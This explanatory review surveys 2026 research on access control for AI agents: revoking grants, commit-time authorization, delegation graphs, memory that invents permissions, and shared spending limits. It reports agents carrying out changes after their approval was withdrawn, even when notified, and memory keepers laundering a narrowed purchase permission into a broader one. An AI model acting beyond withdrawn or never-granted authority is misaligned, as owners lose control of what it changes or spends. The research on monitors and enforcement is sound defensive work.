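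Tight contracts also leave some tasks unfinished. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools and files. They completed only 21% under a version of PORTICO that could not issue grants, so PORTICO's completion rate on these tasks depended mostly on its ability to widen access when the agent needed it.

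In another 42 combinations of contract and model, PORTICO succeeded in 31 and the system without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for a new grant. An owner can see that a task is unfinished but may not notice leftover access. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write and review a contract. That time may determine whether developers use such a system, especially for tasks that take an agent only a few minutes.

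### An invoice whose vendor was blocked

PORTICO closes access when the agent's own work reaches a certain point, but an event elsewhere can also make an approval out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent processing invoice 4711. The company approves changing the invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". Before the agent makes the change, someone adds the vendor to a blocklist. The invoice and the requested change are the same as before, and a ledger that only counted uses would show the approval as unused.

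Their system, EffectMatch, links each approval to a numbered version of the task's data, a version of the agent's plan, one execution, and the source of the approval. Blocking the vendor changes the task's data, so the approval no longer matches and EffectMatch refuses the update. If everything matches, EffectMatch, like Agenra, marks the approval as used before the agent changes anything and doesn't restore it after a crash.

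This works only if EffectMatch tracks the relevant fact. If another department keeps the blocklist in a separate system that nobody has connected to EffectMatch, EffectMatch won't detect that the vendor has been added. But if EffectMatch tracked everything, correcting a phone number could cancel a valid approval.

EffectMatch also checks what the agent's action did. Many databases contain triggers, which are rules that run automatically when data changes. Marking the invoice as paid might send a notification that nobody approved, while the database reports only that the update succeeded. EffectMatch therefore makes the change in a form it can still undo, lists everything that changed, and compares the list with the approved result. If they differ, it reverses the whole change. When an outside service can't hold a change back for inspection, EffectMatch can only record the mismatch afterwards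 and stop later steps that depend on the change.

To test the link between an approval and its execution, Zhang and colleagues took 15 public tasks and presented the correct change under the wrong execution. EffectMatch refused all 45 attempts, and accepted all 45 when the link was removed. They also ran 206 business tasks three times each without faults. EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct results, while a simpler system that discarded the work after any tool error rejected 21 of them, even though the agent had recovered from the error. In this larger test, EffectMatch compared each result with a saved copy of the right answer. A company would have to state the permitted result before the agent acted, which is harder for an unfamiliar task.

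### Checking permission at the moment of change

If an owner withdraws an approval after a system checks it but before the system acts, the system can act without permission. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. Under this proposal, the service that commits a change (makes it permanent) also checks permission in the same indivisible step.

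At that moment, the service needs one complete justification for the change. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly this change. The facts it relied on must still hold, any earlier steps must be finished, and the part of the workflow making the request must not have been cancelled.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. A carelessly designed system might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version. Both checks would pass, because approval 3 is in force and approval 4 names version 8, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

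Similar failures have occurred in products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for problems that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, one OpenClaw flaw let a script run after someone had rewritten the version the user approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is.

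The check can't be left to the model, which may have no chance to make it. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its request. Once the person approves, LangChain runs the request without rechecking the data. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner changed something during the pause, and all 28 requests that reached this stage then took effect without valid permission. When a check was added at the moment a request would take effect, all 28 failed.

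*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar result for agents recovering from errors. Its tests included 112 operations that relied on outdated permission, for example because it had expired or the policy had changed. A fixed check stopped none of them, while looking up the current permission before each sensitive operation stopped all 112. Agents with valid permission still recovered in all 16 cases.

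### Full marks for an unauthorized change

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether ordinary agent benchmarks detect when an agent has lost permission. He used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests and a scorer compares the final database with the correct one. In three retail tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation), he withdrew permission just before the agent's first change.

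Without a permission check, four of the five models made the change in all three tasks, and the scorer gave each of them full credit. The fifth, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, rarely finished a task, but it made one unauthorized change and also got credit for it. The agents couldn't have known about the withdrawal, so these results aren't evidence of disobedience. But someone choosing an agent by its score couldn't tell authorized successes from unauthorized ones.

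A larger experiment tested what agents do when they can find out that their permission no longer holds. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

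| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the others. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice. A status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it after the change. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. A notice can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent its change together with the preparatory step, before it could read the notice.

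An agent can still do useful work after a refusal. In another test, agents built with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, fixed old bugs in the Requests library and tried to publish the result. The owner withdrew permission for the live release after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models made 12 attempts to publish after the withdrawal. A publishing service that didn't check the grant accepted all 12, and the code passed its tests each time, while a service that did check accepted none. In 11 of 12 runs with the check, the agent then published to a staging area for trial releases, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named this fallback, so the result shows that agents can follow a stated alternative, but not that they would find one themselves.

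### The cost of strict checks

Commit-time authorization is hardest when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the changes. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires.

The owner therefore has to choose how long a reservation should last. When sixteen workers shared one overloaded program, almost none of them finished within 100 milliseconds. With a ten-second reservation, they all finished if they were changing separate records, but a withdrawn approval could remain usable for about ten seconds. Checking added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took around 50 milliseconds.

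Strict checks can also cancel approvals that the owner still considers valid. When sixteen workers had permission to change the same version of one record, only one could succeed, because its change created a new version and made the other fifteen permissions out of date. A single agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models grouped two approved changes to one ticket into a single message, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. The agent then has to ask again, even though only its own action changed the ticket.

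### Asking again, or saving the answer

Frequent approval requests can make each approval less meaningful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, but a person who approves almost every one may stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found stronger signs of this in a small study, where 13 of 16 participants chose "Always Allow" to make prompts go away and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

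Saving an approval reduces interruptions but lets the approval apply outside the situation in which the user gave it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user who chooses "don't ask again" for a command such as "npm test" creates a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same code repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. A saved command can later do something different, because its effect depends on files that may change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that saved approvals in production coding agents can persist across tasks and sessions and outlast the context in which users gave them.

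One way to ask for approval less often without making approvals permanent is to cancel only those that a change affects. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a user making two bookings changes the second one's price limit to $120. The system updates the approval for that booking and leaves the first booking's approval unchanged.

Another option is to let users approve a limited range of actions. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, which reuses an approval only for actions inside a boundary the user has accepted. It handled 41.9% of tool calls this way, without a new prompt. Participants chose a limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under an ordinary prompt. Many people therefore seem willing to set limits when the software makes it easy. With only 16 participants, the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact figures.

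In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. But the reviewing model can take a withdrawn approval into account only if another part of the system gives it that information.

Access can end without a prompt to the user, which reduces the conflict between convenience and control. PORTICO closed the grant for the serialization file when the tests passed, without asking anyone. A person has to decide again only if the agent needs the access back. It therefore seems reasonable to end access automatically by default and to require renewed approval only when the facts have changed or a mistake would be hard to undo, as with paying the blocked vendor.

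### Agents that stop running but keep their access

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) describes a survey by the password company 1Password in which 40% of developers said they gave agents access that they didn't revoke when the task was complete. 1Password sells tools for managing such access, so it has an interest in the result.

An agent can keep its access long after anyone last used it. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure probably includes many still in use. The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, although Arrakis's customers may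 not be typical.

An inactive agent can still be a way into a company's systems. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the inactive agents by sending a message to a web address that didn't verify the sender. Those agents would then run with all the access they had kept. A closure event like PORTICO's wouldn't help, because no task is under way and so no tests will pass. An expiry date would end the access even if everyone had forgotten the agent. To revoke it by hand, someone would first have to know that the agent exists, what it can reach, and whether it has passed any access to other agents.

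## What a record must keep so that permissions can be revoked

An agent can also delegate its access to another agent. For example, a manager agent that may export customer data might let a worker agent do the exporting, and the worker might delegate part of the job to a third agent. These grants form a delegation graph, with an arrow from each party that gives access to the party that receives it. When the owner revokes one grant, the software has to work out who else loses access, and a list of current permissions doesn't contain enough information to do that.

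### The same access today, different access tomorrow

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases in which an organization lets a manager agent export data and the manager lets a worker agent do the same. In one case, the worker has no other source of access, while in the other, the organization has also given the worker a grant directly. The worker schedules an export, and the organization revokes the manager's grant before the export runs.

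| Who gave the worker access | Export before the revocation | Export after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The manager only | Allowed | Refused |
| The manager and the organization | Allowed | Allowed |

Before the revocation, the list of agents that may export data is the same in both worlds. So is the fuller list of which parties are connected to which others through any chain of grants. Only the individual grants differ, so software that saved either list but discarded the grants would have to guess whether to run the export after the revocation.

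### Working out who loses access

Databases have had this problem since the 1970s. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade described how users of IBM's System R could grant and revoke access to tables. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, revoking a grant should leave permissions as if nobody had ever made it. Under this rule, called cascading revocation, users lose access that depended on the grant, whether directly or through a chain of later grants, unless they also hold a grant from an independent source.

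The PostgreSQL database follows similar rules. If a user has passed a privilege on, an administrator must add CASCADE to the command that revokes it, or the command fails. CASCADE works only where the database has recorded the links between grants. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *REVOKE(7)*, versions before 16 did not track these links for membership in roles, which work like user groups, so CASCADE had no effect there.

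For agents, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express the rule as a formula. If G is the delegation graph and e is the revoked grant, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid grants connects to the owner, and the backslash means "except". The software traces the chains with and without the revoked grant, then cuts off the agents it reached only with that grant.

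Simpler methods can remove too much access or too little. Cutting off everyone downstream of the manager would stop a worker that has its own grant from the organization. Searching only one company's records would miss an agent at another company whose access came through the manager. Working out the effect of each revocation separately and then combining the results can also fail. If a worker has grants from two managers, revoking either grant alone leaves its access intact, so this method would let the worker keep its access even when both grants are revoked.

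Liu and colleagues tested 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of access. Such graphs therefore occur in working software, but the tests don't measure how common they are in companies. Under the formula, any single source of access is also enough, so it wouldn't suit a company that requires two managers to agree.

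Existing standards don't always preserve the links. Choi and colleagues note that the OAuth standard for exchanging one authorization token for another doesn't require a lasting connection between the two. Whether revoking the original token disables the new one depends on the system.

Revocation also has to cover work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an owner who cancels a task, revokes the agent's authorization token and sees its process stop. A message the agent sent earlier is still waiting in another service's queue, and a shared worker can pick it up and act on it. If the worker also has access from a second owner, shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work, but letting it continue unchanged could complete the cancelled task.

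Zhu and Wang's protocol records which grants each pending job relies on. If one of those grants is revoked, the job may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a grant that is sufficient without the revoked one. If a service can't report which jobs are still pending, the protocol returns "indeterminate" rather than treating the work as stopped.

### Residual authorization state

A record must distinguish two histories if some later sequence of events would be allowed after one but not after the other. Otherwise it can treat them as the same, so it needn't keep the whole history. Choi and colleagues call the information it must keep the residual authorization state.

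Formally, let h be the history so far and z a possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses. Let L be the set of sequences in which every step is permitted when it happens. Then

ρ(h) = {z : hz ∈ L}

where hz means h followed by z. In words, ρ(h) contains every future that would be valid after h. Two histories h and h′ have the same residual authorization state exactly when ρ(h) = ρ(h′).

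In the export example, let z be the sequence "the organization revokes the manager's grant, then the worker exports the data". z belongs to ρ(h) only if h includes the organization's direct grant to the worker. The two worlds therefore have different residual states, even though their current permissions match. Choi and colleagues use a standard result about automata to show that a checker that never errs needs at least one internal state for each distinct ρ(h), and that one for each is enough.

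### Sixty-four histories that look alike

A small construction shows how much a list of permissions can hide. Take an organization, numbered 0, and four agents, numbered 1 to 4. The organization gives agent 1 access, and each agent passes it to the next:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4

All four agents now have access. Six further grants could skip over someone in the chain: 0→2, 0→3, 0→4, 1→3, 1→4 and 2→4. Adding any of these shortcuts changes neither who has access nor who is connected to whom, because the chain already connects each pair. Each shortcut may or may not have been granted, so 2⁶ = 64 histories lead to the same current access.

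Later revocations and attempts to use access can reveal every shortcut. To find out whether 1→4 exists, the organization and agents 2 and 3 each revoke any grant they have made to agent 4. They may do this because the chain still gives them access, and revoking a grant that doesn't exist has no effect. Agent 4 then tries to use its access, which works if 1→4 exists and fails otherwise.

A similar test works for each of the other five shortcuts, so any two of the 64 histories require different decisions in some future. A record that is always right must therefore hold six bits that the list of current permissions leaves out. With N agents there are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred.

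### How the record grows

Let N be the number of agents below the organization and r the number of separate rights, such as exporting data or posting messages. If nobody can revoke a grant, the record needs only one bit for each agent and right to show whether the agent has that right, or about rN bits in total.

If permissions can be revoked, the record must show who granted each right. An agent could have received a right from the organization or from any of the other N−1 agents, so there are N possible sources for each of the N agents, or N² possible grants of each right. For r rights, the record therefore needs about rN² bits.

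An organization can reduce the record's size by allowing each agent only one source for each right. The record then grows in proportion to rN log N, but a worker can no longer hold grants from both the organization and the manager, which would let it keep its access if either grant were revoked.

| Rule | Growth | Size for 100 agents and one right |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | rN | 100 bits |
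| Revocation, one source per agent | rN log N | About 660 bits |
| Revocation, any number of sources | rN² | About 10,000 bits |

Ten thousand bits is 1,250 bytes, less than a page of text, so storage is unlikely to be an obstacle for an ordinary database. The danger is that a summary or a table of current permissions leaves out facts that a later revocation will depend on. The calculation omits the names, dates and purposes that real ledgers also need, and it assumes that anyone who may use a right may also pass it on, which many real systems don't allow.

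### Asking a model to decide

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. Their benchmark consists of pairs of cases with the same current permissions, later revocation and final request, but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always allowing or always refusing scores zero, and random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

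Four open-weight models each received 16 pairs. Given only an extract from the history of at most 256 text tokens (word fragments), three models got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When a trusted ledger also supplied the current decision, every model got 15 or 16 right. With placebo decisions in the same format, all four got none right. The trusted decision was itself the answer, so these results show that the models could follow it, but not that they could work out permissions for themselves.

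The extracts had left out the information that mattered. In a separate test on 32 pairs, GPT-5.6 got 30 right from the full history and none from extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have used them to tell the cases apart.

Longer reasoning can't recover a missing fact. Suppose each shortcut in the earlier construction is equally likely to be present or absent, and a record keeps half the information about which ones are present. Choi and colleagues' error bound implies that a model relying on this record will be wrong about a randomly chosen shortcut at least 11% of the time, however long it reasons.

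A full history doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In another test, four models had to decide from complete transcripts without writing out an analysis, and none got more than three of 128 pairs right. That test also used different cases and wording from the one GPT-5.6 took, so the lack of analysis may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Letting a model keep the record

Long-running agents often work from a memory instead of the full history. To test this, Choi and colleagues had Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 maintain a structured list of grants over 64 events. After every eight events, the model rewrote the list using only its previous version and the new events. The researchers then gave the model a further revocation and had it decide whether to allow a request. For comparison, the same models answered from the full history and from an exact ledger.

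| Model | Own memory | Full history | Exact ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 pairs | 90 of 96 | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 pairs | 86 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact ledger always fitted within the space allowed for the model's memory, so a lack of room doesn't explain the lower scores.

The researchers checked the memories separately from the answers. They loaded each memory into ordinary software and tested what the software would decide after four different revocations. A memory failed if the software couldn't rebuild a valid ledger from it or if the ledger failed any of the tests. Each row of the table covers 32 pairs, grouped by how earlier events had ended some of the agents' access.

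| Model | How access ended | Invalid memory | Valid but failed a test | Passed every test | Model's answers correct when memory passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Direct revocation | 0 | 17 | 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.6 | Cascade | 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6 | Expiry | 0 | 19 | 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 | Direct revocation | 1 | 3 | 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Gemma 4 | Cascade | 32 | 0 | 0 | None to test |
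| Gemma 4 | Expiry | 1 | 1 | 30 | 15 of 30 |

Qwen3.6's main weakness was recording permissions wrongly. When its memory passed the tests, it nearly always answered correctly. By contrast, when permissions expired, Gemma 4 kept an adequate record in 30 pairs but misused it in half of them. After cascades, every pair had at least one invalid memory, for example because Gemma 4 kept a grant but dropped the one it depended on. But when the software skipped the faulty entries, it reached the right decisions in 31 of the 32 pairs, so most of the necessary information was still there.

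These failures need different remedies. A model given only a short extract needs access to the history or ledger, since a better memory format won't supply the missing facts. If a model records changes wrongly, ordinary software can maintain the ledger instead. If it misreads a correct ledger, software can also compute the decision.

### Permissions that nobody granted

Errors in a record can create permissions as well as lose them. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one supplier. An approver later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing system then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". This category grants no permission, but the model keeping the memory adds it to the buyer's permission, and a second model places a $6,000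 order for reception refreshments.

The researchers tested seven models on maintaining memory, with no attacker involved. When the models updated a structured memory step by step, that memory wrongly showed up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests as permitted. The models acting on those memories carried out the requests in 99.0% of trials.

When a model wrote the memory once from the full history, agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests on average, compared with 27.7% after step-by-step updates. Rebuilding the memory from the full history at regular intervals reduced the rate from 27.7% to 4.3%, but the memory keeper had to read up to three times as much text. In one small test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came last, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

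Instructing the memory keeper to record only permissions from authorized approvers was less reliable. It halved the average rate to 13.5%, but in cybersecurity tasks the rate rose from 10.5% to 20.4%.

### What a check before execution can repair

A reference monitor can stop a model's wrong decision from taking effect. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 on 128 cases without an enforced check and 128 cases with a check that compared each proposed action with a trusted ledger. The model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect without the check, and none did with it.

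The check didn't improve the model's decisions, and Qwen3.6 got no complete pair right in either set. A check also can't correct a mistaken refusal. If the model wrongly concludes that the worker has lost access, it never requests the export, so the reference monitor has nothing to approve. Both of GPT-5.6's errors with the full history were refusals of this kind.

The reference monitor must store more than current permissions, because those alone don't show whether the worker should keep its access after the manager's grant is revoked. It must also identify which agent is making the request. Choi and colleagues note that short-lived workers may share one service account, and a service that can identify only the account can't distinguish a worker whose access has ended from one that may continue. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the emerging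 standards for connecting agents cover authentication and broad permissions, so tracking each worker's grants requires a further layer.

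## Spending limits shared among agents

When an agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents, they often draw on one budget, and the software has to keep their combined spending within it. Two agents can both hold permission to export data, but a dollar that one agent spends is no longer available to the other. The same problem arises with any limited quantity, including tool calls, computing time and the text tokens that model providers charge for.

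### Two agents and one balance

Suppose an assistant has $10 for a research task and starts two sub-agents, A and B, which work at the same time. Each checks the balance before it buys anything:

1. A reads the balance and finds $10.
2. B reads the balance and finds $10.
3. A makes a purchase for $6, since $6 is less than $10.
4. B makes a purchase for $6, for the same reason.

Together they have spent $12. Both checks were correct when the agents made them, and the error came from the gap between reading the balance and recording the purchase. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on the order in which the steps run. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses the same amounts to show that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending.

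A lock prevents two agents from spending the same money by letting only one at a time use the balance. Agent A takes the lock, reads $10, subtracts $6 and releases the lock. Agent B then reads $4, which is too little for its purchase, so the runtime refuses it. A doesn't have to hold the lock during its purchase, which might take minutes, but it must subtract the money before releasing the lock. If A only checked the balance under the lock and subtracted the $6 afterwards, B could still read $10.

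The parent agent can avoid a shared balance by splitting its $10 into two budgets of $5 and giving one to each sub-agent. Total spending can't exceed $10, even if A and B never communicate, as long as nobody can copy a budget and the parent doesn't also keep its original $10. But neither sub-agent can then make a $6 purchase, although the locked balance would have covered one. A split of $6 and $4 would allow one, but the parent would have to know in advance which sub-agent needed more.

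### Showing agents the balance

Heng tested whether it is enough to tell every agent how much of the team's limit is left. The test used GPT-6 Sol and TeamBench, a benchmark in which one agent plans, a second runs commands and a third checks the result. In one task, the team shared a limit of 20 commands.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
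| Agents can read the current count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Runtime refuses further commands after 20 | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |

Showing agents the command count more than halved the number of commands they ran, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When the runtime enforced the limit, agents requested between one and 32 commands beyond it, which the runtime refused. Teams made about as much progress on the task with enforcement as without it. When the limit was split between agents, with 14 commands reserved for the one that ran the work and six for the one that checked it, no team exceeded it in five runs.

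An earlier round of the experiment failed because the guard counted entries in the task's internal ledger, while the limit applied to shell commands. Teams ran between 22 and 67 commands without triggering the guard.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports of agents that had spent more than their owners intended. Khan searched the public GitHub pages of 21 agent frameworks and tools for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", reviewed 167 candidates, and kept 110, each of which stated a loss, explained how the failure happened, or had an acknowledgement from the developers. Khan counted 63 of these as confirmed incidents from 2023 to early 2026. The other 47 were mostly about missing features that developers had acknowledged or users had requested.

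A second person labelled the reports independently and agreed with Khan on 89% of them. Those labels, such as "fixed bug" and "feature request", don't correspond exactly to the categories behind the count of 63, so that number depends more on Khan's own judgement than the agreement rate suggests. The two agreed much less about causes, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table, which gives five of the eight causes, is therefore only a rough guide.

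| What went wrong | Reports, out of 110 | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept retrying | 27 | 12 |
| Cost records were missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| The context kept growing | 13 | 7 |
| The framework had no working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to sub-agents multiplied the spending | 11 | 6 |

One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop compacting its context. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a second model that observed the agent's work used up to two million text tokens in one call. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it. A catalogue of bug reports would probably contain few such cases anyway, since people rarely report prevented losses.

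The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because their public records mentioned budget problems, left out closed products such as Cursor, and had no figures for how many people ran agents without trouble. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found similar reports in 12, so the problem isn't confined to the original sample. The chance that any one agent will overspend is still unknown.

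### A budget the program cannot copy

Khan then wrote a library in the programming language Rust to prevent one group of these failures. Rust tracks which part of a program owns each value. If a budget were an ordinary number, the program could copy it and give "10" to each of two sub-agents. Khan's library makes the budget a type of value that the program can't copy. Passing it to a sub-agent moves it, and the program can no longer use the variable that held it.

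The main operations all take a budget away and return something new:

- **Split** takes the $10 budget and returns two smaller ones, such as $6 and $4.
- **Spend** takes a budget and returns what is left, with a receipt for the amount set aside.
- **Merge** takes two budgets and returns one, so a parent can collect what its sub-agents didn't use.

Suppose a programmer tries to give the same $10 to both A and B. The first instruction moves the budget to A. The second tries to move it to B, but the variable no longer holds anything, so the compiler reports "use of moved value" and stops the build. It also rejects code that clones a budget, spends from the same one twice, or uses the parent's budget after splitting it. Khan wrote nine small programs with errors of this kind, and the compiler rejected all nine.

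The type is affine, so the program can drop a budget it no longer needs. Agents often finish under budget or stop after an error, and with a linear type programmers would have to add code to dispose of the remaining money at every point where that could happen. Dropping a budget never causes overspending, but the compiler won't report an error if A finishes with $3 left and the program fails to return it.

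The protection also depends on which code can create budgets. Code that can create one can give itself another $10, so Khan's library lets only an approved list of files call the function that does this. The compiler's guarantee covers only a single running program, so agents on different machines need another way to share a limit. None of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust. Most are in Python, which has no affine types, so few of the developers who reported these problems could use the library without rewriting their software.

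A system that prevents agents from copying a budget can still get the amounts wrong. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system for programming agents in which splitting a budget also removes the sub-agent's share from the parent, though the program checks this at run time, not at compile time. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 could give a sub-agent minus $5 and end up with $15. The developers fixed this in the next version. Khan's library stores budgets as whole numbers that can't be negative.

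### The arithmetic that enforces the limit

The Rust compiler can check that a program hasn't copied a budget, but it can't determine what a call to a language model will cost. Khan's library therefore enforces the dollar limit while the program runs. Before each call, it estimates the most the call could cost and subtracts that from the budget. If the budget is too small, the library doesn't make the call. Afterwards, it adds back the difference between the estimate and the charge the provider reports.

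For example, suppose B has $4 and the next call could cost up to $1.50. The library reserves $1.50, which leaves $2.50 for anything else. The call turns out to cost $0.40, so the library returns $1.10 and B has $3.60. If the original budget is B₀, then at every moment

available + reserved + charged ≤ B₀

The total can be lower than B₀ because the program may have dropped some money. The library never reserves more than is available, so the amount available can't fall below zero and the charges can't exceed B₀. This assumes that no call costs more than its reservation and that the provider reports its charges correctly.

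Many existing controls don't reserve money in advance. Khan tested the library and five of these controls on an agent that kept retrying a failed step, with a limit of two cents. All five controls overspent in all 30 runs, and the library never did. Three of the five, from the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps. The catalogue shows that people use such limits to control spending, although their designers didn't intend them for that. In another test, an agent limited to five rounds spent almost 14 times its dollar limit. The other two controls tracked dollars only after each call finished, so they allowed the call that broke the limit and blocked the next one.

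### Locks, types and a four-line counter

Reserving money doesn't require a special type. In a test with one agent, Khan replaced the Rust library with a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates. The counter did just as well and never overspent in 30 runs.

The type could make a difference only when several agents shared a budget, so Khan had three sub-agents try to make one call each at the same time. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. In the first four versions, each call cost 23, and the versions that reserved money in advance set aside at least 31 per call.

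| Version | Limit | Runs over the limit | Calls made per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Python, locked | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. Both the typed and the properly locked versions stayed within the limit every time. But with the typed version, code that makes the same mistake as the unlocked version doesn't compile, so the limit doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to add a lock.

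When a limit of 60 units was split among the sub-agents, each received 20, which was less than the reservation for a single call, so none of them did any work. The locked Python version completed one call under the same limit.

These results show how the failure happens but not how often it does. Khan wrote the unlocked code for the test and set the model to answer almost identically each time, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. The unlocked code is also safe whenever the limit covers all three calls. The last row is the weakest evidence because its calls used a shorter prompt and cost only one unit each, so they couldn't have exceeded the limit even without a lock. The lock did admit only one call at a time, as intended.

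A program can also combine the two methods. Khan added the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and ran four sub-agents on a shared budget of five cents. A lock protected the shared balance, and the type prevented any sub-agent from copying the money it had reserved. The sub-agents spent four cents in total and completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Those counts would have been hard to predict when splitting the budget in advance.

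### Reserving too much or too little

A cautious estimate prevents overspending but leaves money unused. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's standard method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The library returns the excess after each call, but other sub-agents can't use it until then. Near the end of a budget, the excess can block calls that the owner could afford. In a test with one agent in Rig, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks before the library refused the rest with almost one cent of the five-cent budget left. Calls had cost less than a fifth of a cent on average, but the library was reserving more than five times the actual cost.

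Better estimates reduce this waste. A method that adjusts to earlier calls typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Counting the text tokens exactly before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to the call. This delay might be too long for an agent that makes thousands of small calls, but could be acceptable for one that makes a few expensive calls.

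Hidden reasoning creates the opposite risk, because a reservation based on the visible answer can be too small. Many models produce reasoning text that the user never receives but still pays for. According to Khan, this text can be five to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and some providers' limits on output length don't cover it. Khan recommends first setting the provider's separate limit on reasoning, then including that amount in each reservation.

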